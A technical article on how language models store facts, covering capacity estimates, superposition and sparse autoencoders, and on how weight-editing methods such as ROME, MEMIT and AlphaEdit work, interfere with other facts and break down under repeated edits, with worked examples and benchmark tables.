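These results help explain why training would favour shared weights. If the loss falls whenever the model gets one more fact right, an arrangement that stores 150 times as many facts has a large advantage, and the loss doesn't measure how easy the model is to edit. However, the results only show what a network can store. Training might not find such an efficient arrangement, and the keys in a real model are not random.

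### Bits per parameter

The number of facts a model can store depends on what counts as a fact, since a passport number contains much more information than the answer to a yes-or-no question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore measured capacity in bits. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen attributes such as birth date, university and employer, and trained models only on these biographies. Specifying one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, and one person's attributes total about 47 bits.

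Across a wide range of sizes and shapes, models that had seen each fact 1,000 times during training stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. With 100 exposures, they stored about one. Rounding the trained weights to eight bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to four bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

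Later estimates vary. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of GPT-style models. They measured about 3.6 bits per parameter on random data, which leaves nothing to generalise from. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this figure with Allen-Zhu and Li's into a range of two to four. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which followed a similar procedure with random labels, found about 0.78 for its family of transformers. For the corrections that LoRA trains, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 on one 1.5-billion-parameter model and treats that as a lower bound. The number apparently depends on the network, the data and the length of training. The finding that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters is more stable.

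Measuring a model's capacity doesn't show where it stores a fact. At two bits per parameter, the information about one invented person takes up the equivalent of about 24 weights, but it need not be stored in any particular 24 weights. Similarly, a compressed archive may use an average of 3,000 bytes per document, but there may be no set of 3,000 bytes that someone could delete to remove one document.

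Several experiments suggest that attention weights can store facts too. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, models with no MLP layers stored about two bits per parameter after enough training. Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 1,024 random facts. Models with fewer MLP weights could still reach nearly 100% accuracy if they had more attention weights, and vice versa, as long as they had enough attention to pick out the relevant words. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes transformers with an MLP layer designed to store a given set of facts. When judged only by accuracy on the training data, these transformers stored two to eight times as many facts as under a stricter test, which suggests that the attention layer around the MLP was storing some of them.

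If a large model has more capacity than its training data can use, lack of space need not force its facts to share weights. But real models may be closer to full than the Wikipedia comparison suggests, because they also use their weights to learn grammar, code, many languages and a lot of text of little value. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts junk text with one part useful text, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less of the useful knowledge. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. This suggests that rarer facts, at least, compete for the weights with everything else in the data.

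### Superposition

The associative memory takes its keys as given, but a language model's keys are activations that it has to compute, so we also need to know whether training produces activations that overlap. Elhage and colleagues studied this in very small networks and found that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "this text is about France", that the network represents as a direction.

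Their network squeezes n features, listed in a vector x, into m dimensions and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The vector b lets the network subtract a small amount, and the function ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so weak signals disappear. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features count more than others in the loss.

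With five features in two dimensions and 0% sparsity, the trained network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon.

When features are sparse, a network can represent two of them in one dimension with few errors. It gives them opposite directions by computing h = x₁ − x₂, then recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only x₁ is active, h is positive, so the network recovers x₁ exactly and correctly sets x₂ to zero. When both are active, they partly cancel and the network gets both wrong. At 80% sparsity, this happens in only 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2), and at 90%, in 1%.

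ReLU is essential to this. In a larger test with 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues also trained a network without ReLU. It always represented the five most important features and ignored the rest. With ReLU, the network represented more features as sparsity increased, and the less important ones began to share dimensions first.

Facts are very sparse by this standard, since hardly any passage mentions both the capital of France and the symbol for gold. A language model therefore benefits greatly from storing them in overlapping directions. The overlap can cause errors when two facts come up together. These errors would be common in training if facts were less sparse, but they add very little to the training loss because such pairs are rare.

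But Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far results from such simple networks apply to real ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call superposition an initial theory that might still be disproven. The toy features are also independent of one another, unlike real facts, which come in related groups.

### An attempt to read a fact neuron by neuron

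In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, looks up which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. A first name or surname alone is often a poor clue to the sport, so the model has to combine the two and look up the pair.

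They found that the first two attention layers combine the parts of an athlete's name at its last token. Five early MLP layers then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the athlete's sport, and later attention heads move the sport to the end of the prompt. When run on the combined name without the rest of the model, the five MLP layers gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

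How those five layers do it remained unclear, because the evidence did not fit either of two hypotheses. The first was that individual neurons respond to a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and directly add the sport. But the neurons that affected the answer most were already receiving signals that depended on the combination, so earlier neurons must have partly combined the names. The second was that the first few of these layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which the later ones look up. The classifier should then have done no better than guessing on the early layers, but its accuracy rose steadily from one layer to the next.

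The team largely gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They could not trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to a single layer. They attributed this to the facts being unrelated, which leaves no pattern for a neat mechanism to exploit. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so training can settle on any of a huge number of messy solutions.

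The study is good evidence that a fact need not have its own neurons, but weaker evidence that no simple description exists. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons in total, and 1,500 facts are too few to determine what each neuron does. The team said it could not rule out success with other methods.

### Would other coordinates separate the facts?

Perhaps the facts only look entangled because researchers examine neurons one at a time. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each of two neurons responds to both features. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The features still don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes would give each its own coordinate. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues, a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition.

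Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better coordinates. In the usual version, a small extra network takes a vector of activations h from one layer of a language model and computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

where z has many more entries than h. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make ĥ close to h, with a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. The columns of D are the directions it finds, and researchers name each one by looking at the texts that activate it.

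Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in many languages and to pictures. When researchers raised this feature's activation to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The feature was spread over many neurons but compact in other coordinates.

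Researchers disagree about how closely these directions match what the model uses. Drawing on recent work, Beckmann and Queloz note that a feature may fail to generalise to new data, split into several narrower ones, or reflect a statistical artefact. In other recent tests, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures. On synthetic data, where researchers know the true features, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well and still recover those features poorly. Changing the sparsity penalty can also change which features appear. Researchers have proposed fixes for some of these problems, but a good reconstruction and a plausible label are not enough to show that the model uses a direction.

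Even a perfect set of features would not make the weights separable. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other. With more than d keys, some are weighted sums of others, as k₃ = 0.6 k₁ + 0.8 k₂ was, and this remains true in any coordinates. The autoencoder avoids the limit by giving each feature its own entry in a much longer list, but the language model's matrices still act on the short vector h. The autoencoder can therefore help show which features are active, but it does not provide separate weights to change.

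The objection is partly right for small groups of facts. The number of independent keys for an MLP layer's second matrix is limited by the number of neurons, which is 14,336 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, so a few hundred well-chosen keys could easily be independent of one another. An edit could then leave all of those facts unchanged, but not every fact the layer helps to recall.

### Overlap that reflects meaning

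Limited space makes even unrelated facts overlap, so facts about gold and France are as likely to share weights as facts about France and Belgium. Some facts also overlap because they have something in common. This kind of overlap let Hinton and colleagues' network extend a fact about chimpanzees to gorillas.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show how a network can build its memory around such similarities. In the associative-memory results, random vectors stand for the subjects and the matrix contains all the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues let training choose the subjects' vectors as well. They prove that a small network can then recall the facts by storing the answers in those vectors. The vector for France, for example, would be a sum of parts for Paris, French, the euro and so on, and the MLP layer would only select the part that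 answers the question. For N subjects with R relations each, the vectors need a number of dimensions proportional to R log N, which grows very slowly as subjects are added.

One-layer transformers trained on synthetic facts learned a similar arrangement. In a further test, the researchers kept a trained MLP layer fixed and gave the subjects new vectors, built for a completely different set of facts. The layer returned the new answers, so it can't have been storing the old ones.

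In such a network, two countries with the same official language have similar vectors because they share an answer. Changing the network's answer for France's capital would mean editing France's own vector. Editing the MLP layer instead would change how the network extracts capitals from vectors in general, and could disturb the answer for every country.

It is uncertain how closely large language models follow this design. Ravfogel and colleagues ran only preliminary tests on pretrained models, and they note that for names that span several tokens, the structured vector might first appear in the middle layers. Earlier layers would then have to compute it, as the five MLP layers in Pythia seem to do for athletes. These earlier layers may still have to pack many unrelated names into the same weights, so a model could have both kinds of overlap, at different depths.

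The two kinds of overlap should respond differently to a larger model. Accidental overlap between random keys shrinks as 1/√d, so quadrupling the width d would halve it. Overlap between France and Belgium would probably remain, because it helps the model predict text about both. When this kind of overlap causes an edit to change other answers, it is also harder to judge whether those changes are errors. If an edit to France's capital changes the model's answer about the symbol for gold, that is clearly an error, but if it changes an answer about the French government, the new answer may be what portability requires.

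## How a weight edit works and why it disturbs other facts

In the memory with three keys in two dimensions, any change to the answer about gold also shifted the output for France, *Hamlet* or both. The best-known weight-editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, treat part of a language model as a much larger memory of the same kind and are designed to keep such side effects small.

### The ROME update

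ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, changes only the W_down matrix of one MLP layer, called W below. Here a key is the layer's whole list of match strengths, and a value is the vector that W returns for that key.

To change the model's answer for France's capital to Lyon, ROME first computes kₑ, the key for France (e for "edited"). It runs the model on several short snippets of text, each followed by the name, and averages the match strengths at the name's last token. To find a value vₑ that leads to the new answer, it freezes all the weights and uses gradient descent to adjust the layer's output at that token until the model gives "Lyon" a high probability. An extra term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "France is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats France as a country.

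The new matrix, W + ΔW, has to return vₑ for the key kₑ. Since vₑ − Wkₑ is the change in output that the edit needs, call it δ. Very many matrices ΔW produce this change, and ROME picks the one that changes the outputs for the stored keys k₁, k₂, … as little as possible:

minimise Σᵢ ‖ΔW kᵢ‖², subject to ΔW kₑ = δ

The sum depends on the stored keys only through the matrix C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ, which summarises how large the keys' components are in each direction. Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, but C can be estimated without one, as Meng and colleagues did by running the model on text from Wikipedia.

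The method of Lagrange multipliers gives the condition

ΔW C = g kₑᵀ

for some vector g, and so ΔW = g kₑᵀC⁻¹. Multiplying both sides by kₑ and using the requirement ΔW kₑ = δ gives g = δ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ). The update is therefore

ΔW = δ · kₑᵀC⁻¹ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the same formula from a slightly different starting point. They assume that W already fits the stored key-value pairs as well as any matrix can, and look for the new matrix that fits them best while mapping kₑ to vₑ.

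The update is a column of numbers, δ, multiplied by a row. The row determines which inputs trigger a change and how strongly, while δ determines the direction in which the output moves. For any other key k, the output shifts by

ΔW k = δ · (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The fraction is the interference coefficient. If it is 0, the edit doesn't change that key's output, and if it is 1, the edit moves that output as far as it moves the edited fact's output.

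### An edit to the three-fact memory

In the small memory, the keys were k₁ = (1, 0) for the capital of France, k₂ = (0, 1) for the author of *Hamlet* and k₃ = (0.6, 0.8) for the symbol for gold. The matrix C has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and its inverse has the rows (0.82, −0.24) and (−0.24, 0.68). For an edit to k₁, the row in the update is proportional to (0.82, −0.24), and the coefficients are:

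- France: 0.82 / 0.82 = 1
- *Hamlet*: −0.24 / 0.82 ≈ −0.29
- gold: (0.6 × 0.82 − 0.8 × 0.24) / 0.82 ≈ 0.37

Adding δk₁ᵀ to the matrix would have left *Hamlet* unchanged and shifted gold by 0.6 times the intended change. ROME's update introduces a small error for *Hamlet* but shifts gold by less, which reduces the sum of the squared coefficients from 0.36 to 0.22. No other way of making this edit to the memory gives a lower sum.

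Even so, the edit can cause a wrong answer. Suppose vₑ is exactly the value for Lyon, with length 1 and at right angles to the other three values. The scores then change as follows.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris 1, Au 0.6 | Lyon 1 |
| Author of *Hamlet* | Shakespeare 1, Au 0.8 | Shakespeare 1, Au 0.98, Paris 0.29, Lyon −0.29 |
| Symbol for gold | Au 1, Shakespeare 0.8, Paris 0.6 | Shakespeare 0.8, Au 0.78, Lyon 0.37, Paris 0.23 |

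After an edit changes France's capital to Lyon, the memory returns "Shakespeare" as the symbol for gold. The old output for France contained a trace of "Au", which did no harm because "Paris" scored higher. The edit removes this trace, and 37% of the removal carries over to the output for gold, where "Au" was the right answer.

The damage also depends on which fact someone edits. For gold, ROME's update has the same side effects as simply adding a term to the matrix, including a shift of 0.6 for France. Editing gold therefore affects France more than editing France affects gold.

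### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT can insert many facts at once. If the columns of Kₑ are the new keys and the columns of R are the changes their outputs need, its update for one layer is

ΔW = R Kₑᵀ (λC + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

Here C is an average over the old keys instead of a sum, and λ sets how much the old facts count relative to the new ones. MEMIT allows some error in the values the new keys return if this prevents a larger disturbance to the old facts.

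It also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, so each matrix changes less. For a single fact in a single layer, however, its update is a scaled-down version of ROME's, which reduces the disturbance and the intended change by the same proportion.

Inserting facts in one batch is also easier than inserting them one after another. In a batch, all the new keys enter the same calculation, which can balance them against each other. When the edits are made one at a time, facts inserted earlier get no special protection, because C is estimated from ordinary text.

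AlphaEdit (2025) tries to avoid interference altogether by changing the matrix only in directions that the stored keys do not use. It finds these directions from C and builds a matrix P that projects any key onto them. If a stored key k has no component in these directions, then Pk = 0, so an update of the form ΔW P does not change the output for k. AlphaEdit also includes the keys of earlier edits in its calculation, to reduce the damage that later edits do to those earlier edits.

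This approach fails in the small memory because the keys for *Hamlet* and gold already span the plane, leaving no unused direction for an edit to France. If only gold needed protecting, an update with the row (1, −0.75) would work, since its product with gold's key, (0.6, 0.8), is zero. But that update would shift the output for *Hamlet* by −0.75 of the intended change, much worse than ROME's −0.29.

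A real layer has far more room because its keys have thousands of dimensions, and ordinary text uses some directions much more than others. But hardly any direction is completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if its use falls below a set threshold. Facts that rarely appear in the text used to compute C may depend on those directions. The edited key also needs a component in them, and the smaller it is, the larger the change to the weights has to be.

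### Interference in real models

Hu and colleagues computed interference coefficients for 128 facts from CounterFact in every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 13B. Each coefficient describes how far an edit to one fact would shift the output for another. If edits had no side effects, each layer's 128 × 128 matrix of coefficients would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Every layer of every model had nonzero values off the diagonal.

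Most of these values were close to zero, positive about as often as negative, but a few were very large. In the first layer of four models, the coefficient between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. At 1.00, an edit that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would shift the output for Bukovsky just as much. The coefficient between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 was also 1.00 in GPT-J.

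Hu and colleagues attribute such pairs to related meanings, since both men are native Russian speakers and both products are operating systems. Spelling may be a simpler explanation, because both surnames end in "ovsky" and both version numbers end in ".1". After only one layer, the vector at the last token probably still depends mostly on that token. A coefficient that is high in the first layer may not stay high in the layers that editors usually change.

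Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, larger models generally showed less interference. Hu and colleagues measured this by kurtosis, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are far from it. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size, as expected if keys with more dimensions overlap less by accident. But kurtosis can be high even when a few coefficients are very large, and the strongest pairs persisted as the models grew. A larger model may therefore make the typical edit safer without improving the worst case.

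They also found that the keys in Llama 3 8B were mostly close to right angles to each other after being "whitened" (rescaled by C so that all directions carry equal weight). They take this as a sign that models would store facts at right angles if they had enough capacity. The inference is weak, because whitening removes the directions that keys share, and most pairs of vectors in thousands of dimensions would then be nearly at right angles anyway. The nonzero coefficients are better evidence, since they follow from the update formula. They measure how far an output vector would move, which may not be far enough to change the answer.

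### Facts about the same subject

The formula predicts the most interference between facts about the same subject. For example, the prompts "France's capital is" and "France's currency is" produce exactly the same vectors at "France" in every layer, because each vector depends only on the tokens so far. The two prompts therefore have the same key at "France", and any change to W shifts both outputs there by the same amount, whatever C and P are.

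The model may still answer "euro" if later layers can extract the currency from the shifted vector. If France's vector is roughly a sum of parts for Paris, French, the euro and so on, as in the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues, then a perfect δ would replace the Paris part and leave the rest. ROME's search for vₑ only weakly favors such a change. The extra loss term penalizes changes in how the model continues "France is a", but it doesn't directly cover the currency.

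In the prompt "The capital of France is", the relation ("capital") comes before the subject ("France"), so the vector at "France" can already reflect the relation. How well a fact survives an edit to another fact about the same subject may therefore depend on the prompt's word order.

*CLARE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these effects from changes to facts with no obvious connection to the edited one. Changing a person's birthplace may alter the model's answers about their other attributes, but editing a political fact may also alter an answer about music. The paper describes DiKE, a 2025 editor that uses a separate module to protect other facts about the same subject but does not address unrelated subjects.

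### Predicting which facts will change

If engineers knew which facts an edit was likely to disturb, they could test those facts afterwards or protect them in advance. One predictor, GradSim, compares gradients. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on fact A, which lists how that loss would change with each weight, and g_B the same for fact B. A small training step on A then changes the loss on B by approximately

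−η g_A · g_B

where η is the step size. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on A also changes the model's answer about B. But editors such as ROME change only one matrix or a few, and they don't follow the gradient, so much of what GradSim compares is irrelevant to them.

Baser and colleagues propose a simpler predictor, CLaRE. It takes the residual stream vector at the last token of each subject, in a single middle layer, and computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

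CLaRE(A, B) = (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖)

The layer is the last one in the region that causal tracing identifies, which is layer 9 in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. Processing each fact takes only part of one run of the model and no gradients. In Llama 3, the stored vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for the gradient.

To test both predictors, Baser and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of facts for each model, edited the first fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output on the second changed. They used five editors, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The table gives the range of rank correlations across models and editors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted order of the pairs matched the measured order exactly.

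| Measure of change in the second fact | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the scores of all tokens | 0.39–0.69 | 0.80–0.92 |
| Change in the log-probability of the original answer | 0.31–0.60 | 0.70–0.85 |

CLaRE did better than GradSim in every combination, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The main results give correlations of 0.80 to 0.88 for Llama 3 on the first measure, but a second analysis gives only 0.62 to 0.71, even though it is supposed to use the same pairs and includes the same layer. The lower figures still exceed GradSim's 0.39 to 0.47 for that model. The sampling may also have raised the correlations for both predictors. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects under AlphaEdit, and these are easier to rank than random pairs, most of which may hardly change.

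They then computed the scores for a collection of 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen scored above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, or 11% of the collection. Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial also ranked among the five most connected facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Protecting only the other facts about Kate Winslet would therefore miss most of the facts that CLaRE marks as at risk.

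These links are predictions based on similarity, since nobody edited all 11,427 facts one by one. Baser and colleagues say their evidence is correlational and that they haven't yet built the scores into an editor. Their main comparison is only between CLaRE and GradSim. The interference coefficient would also be a natural comparison, because it gives the exact shift in the edited layer's output when that layer receives the same key as before.

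### Breakdown under repeated edits

A model in regular use would need many edits over time, and their side effects can add up. In Hu and colleagues' extension of the ROME formula, the output for stored fact j has shifted after n edits by

Σᵢ pᵢⱼ δᵢ

where pᵢⱼ is the coefficient between edit i and fact j, and δᵢ is the intended change in edit i. For a fact that someone has already edited, only the later edits count, so the oldest edits suffer most.

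Hu and colleagues conclude that the interference grows linearly and without limit, as it would if all the shifts pointed the same way. But the coefficients they measured were positive about as often as negative, so many shifts should cancel. With a typical coefficient of 0.01 and intended changes of similar size, 1,000 shifts would add up to ten times one intended change if they all pointed the same way, but only about a third of one intended change if their directions were random. Real edits probably fall in between, because edits to facts that share a subject or a topic may shift each other's outputs in similar directions.

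Repeated edits do cause breakdown, and with some editing methods it happens quickly. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with facts from ZsRE, a question-answering data set. The table shows reliability, in percent, after increasing numbers of edits.

| Editor | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Full set |
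|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

When reliability fell to zero, the other three test scores did too, so the models had lost far more than the edited facts. MEND, which trains a second network to compute the edits, scored zero on all four tests after only ten edits.

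Even the scores for single edits are lower than the near-perfect ones in many earlier papers. Those papers often used teacher forcing, in which the test program gives the model the correct answer up to each token, so the model only has to predict the next one. Ren and colleagues let the models write the whole answer and used another language model to judge whether the answer had the right meaning. The judge agreed with human annotators in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

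If interference accumulates, accuracy should fall gradually, and AlphaEdit's scores fit this pattern. MEMIT's fall from 71% to zero between 500 and 1,000 edits is harder to explain. The errors may have built up until the model stopped working, or one very bad edit may have broken it. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work that traced such failures to excessively large updates. Testing the model after every edit in that interval would help show whether the failure was gradual or came from a single edit.

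### The argument from low-variance directions

Interference coefficients describe which inputs an edit affects. Ren and colleagues instead examine the directions in which the layer's output moves. They argue that outputs hardly vary in some directions, so even a small change there is large compared with the normal variation.

To measure this, they ran a model on n = 100,000 texts and found the main directions u₁, u₂, … in which a layer's output vectors vary. The typical size of the output in direction k is σₖ/√n, where σₖ is the singular value for that direction. If an edit changes the output by Δh, its relative effect is

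Rₖ = √n |uₖ · Δh| / σₖ

R is the amount an edit shifts outputs in a given direction, divided by how much they normally vary in that direction. If outputs normally vary by 10 in one direction and by 0.001 in another, an edit that shifts them by 0.01 in both gives R = 0.001 in the first and R = 10 in the second. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 57 million times the smallest. In the worst case, T similar edits push in the same direction and multiply R by T.

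The central theorem is that a change of a given size has the largest relative effect where σₖ is smallest. This follows almost directly from the definition, since dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result. It is harder to show that a large R damages the model, because later layers receive the actual change, which may be tiny even when R is huge, and Ren and colleagues do not assume that the low-variance directions carry any meaning.

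Judging by their own measurements, a large R is not enough to break a model. After one edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, 4,095 of the 4,096 output directions in several layers of this model had an R above 1. All three edited models still worked, and the one edited with AlphaEdit kept working for more than 1,000 edits. The average R in layer 5 was 339, but almost all of it came from a single direction, where R was about 1.4 million. The normal signal in that direction is so weak that it may be partly rounding error.

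The theory rests on a condition that Ren and colleagues call "dimensional collapse", in which outputs occupy far fewer directions than are available. This collapse is also mild in most of the layers they list. By their measure of effective rank, the outputs used 76% to 80% of the available directions in layers 5 to 25. The share was much lower only near the end of the model, at 50% in layer 30 and 25% in layer 31.

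They then tested whether models did worse when R was higher. The rank correlation between R and reliability, over increasing numbers of edits, was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But both quantities change as edits accumulate, so anything else that grows with the number of edits could show the same correlation. For AlphaEdit, R's correlations with reliability (−0.20) and portability (+0.35) were not statistically significant. Ren and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's restriction to unused directions may explain the difference. They call their theory a "falsifiable hypothesis". It is a plausible account of how damage might spread, but there is little evidence so far that it is the cause.

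### AlphaEdit compared with retrieval

AlphaEdit lasted longest, but many of its edits were of limited use. The next table gives the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the full set of ZsRE edits. Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) leaves the weights unchanged. It retrieves the new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. GRACE also leaves the original weights unchanged, but it replaces activations when an input closely matches a stored edit.

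| | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
| GRACE | 60.34 | 2.69 | 10.91 | 3.33 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

After an edit with AlphaEdit, the model usually gave the new answer to the original question, and did so more than half the time when the question was reworded. It rarely answered questions about the new fact's consequences correctly. GRACE's edits were too narrow and hardly worked beyond the original wording.

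The locality scores here appear to measure how often the model answers unrelated questions correctly. Locality usually measures how many of those answers stay unchanged after an edit, which would give the unedited model a score of 100%. Instead it scores 14.26%, and an unedited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scores 15.5% in a separate test. If so, AlphaEdit's score of 8.38% means that its accuracy on unrelated questions is about 40% lower than the unedited model's, not that more than 90% of the answers changed.

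Ren and colleagues also checked whether answers to unrelated questions matched the unedited model's token for token. After sequential edits, 1.31% of answers matched with AlphaEdit, 45.96% with SCR and 100% with GRACE. The test is strict, because an answer fails if a single word differs, even when its meaning is the same. Still, SCR's result shows that adding retrieved text to the prompt can also disturb unrelated answers.

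SCR had the highest average score in every comparison of editing methods, across several models and data sets, but it did not win on every measure. With Qwen3-14B, for example, ROME reached 68.49% reliability on single edits and SCR reached 49.27%. SCR also answered more slowly, with an average inference time of 1.75 after 1,000 edits, compared with 0.83 for AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds for each edit, while adding a fact to SCR's store took almost no time.

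AlphaEdit's results also depended heavily on the model and settings. On Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, its reliability under sequential editing was close to zero with both settings that Ren and colleagues tried. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the strength of one penalty from 1 to 10 raised reliability from 37.20% to 66.72%. Its 69.49% is better seen as a good result for one model than as typical of the method.

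### Preserved reasoning

One experiment by Ren and colleagues is an exception to their conclusion that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities. They edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Before any edits, it averaged 53.47%.

| Editor | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
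|---|---|---|
| ROME | 50.73 | 0.00 |
| RECT | 45.10 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | 53.92 | 53.12 |

RECT is a variant of ROME that limits the size of the update. With AlphaEdit, the score barely changed after 100 edits. The average on three broader tests of knowledge and reasoning fell only from 54.24% to 52.88%, although the score on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 28.79% to 24.75%. An editor can thus preserve a general skill such as arithmetic while disturbing individual facts. The model probably uses the directions behind general skills all the time when it processes ordinary text, so they would be well represented in C, whereas a rarely mentioned fact may have little weight there.

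In one of the failed edits to this model, the researchers tried to make it name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's written reasoning began with "Dagobert?", went on to treat Eteocles as a Frankish king, and ended with Clovis I, which was neither the new answer nor the true one.

All these tests stop at 100 edits for mathematics and somewhat over 1,000 for facts. Ren and colleagues list several newer editors, including AnyEdit and AdaEdit from 2025, that they did not include in these tests. The results rule out ROME and MEMIT, as tested here, for long sequences of single edits, but a better way of choosing the update could still extend the limit AlphaEdit reached.

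## Why an edit can leave the old fact and its consequences in place

An edit can also change too little. When Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, the edited model rarely got the consequences of a new fact right. After such an edit, the model can give either the new fact or the old one, depending on how someone asks.

### Consequences of an edit

Suppose Anna works for Acme, a company with headquarters in Lyon, and someone edits the model so that the headquarters are in Turin. To answer "Italy" when asked which country Anna works in, the edited model has to combine three facts: Anna works for Acme, Acme is in Turin, and Turin is in Italy. If it answers "France", a consequence of the old fact has survived the edit.

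A ripple effect is any change, wanted or unwanted, that an edit causes in other facts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced RippleEdits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). It contains about 5,000 edits, with questions that test for both wanted and unwanted changes. They took the facts from Wikidata and wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for a fixed list of relations. Some edits were facts recently added to Wikidata. Others were false, such as one that gave Bill Gates a new spouse called Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. The table applies their six criteria to Acme.

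| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country is Acme in? | Italy |
| Compositionality I | Which river flows through the city where Acme has its headquarters? | The Po |
| Compositionality II | In which city does Anna's employer have its headquarters? | Turin |
| Subject aliasing | Where does Acme Industries (the company's full name) have its headquarters? | Turin |
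| Preservation | If the edit only adds an office in Turin, where are Acme's other offices? | As before |
| Relation specificity | Who founded Acme? | As before |

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Results were better on larger models, and edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best but was still far from perfect.

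MQuAKE, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues released the same year, uses longer chains, of two to four facts. Each test changes one or more of these facts and includes a question whose answer is at the end of the chain, like the one about Anna's country. Models edited with the methods of the time recalled the changed facts well but failed on most of these questions.

Later editing methods still have this problem. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, using the part of RippleEdits about popular subjects. They also added their own method to existing ones. The scores are percentages.

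| Editor | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Both kinds of composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT with ChainEdit | 90.0 | 58.7 | 37.4 |
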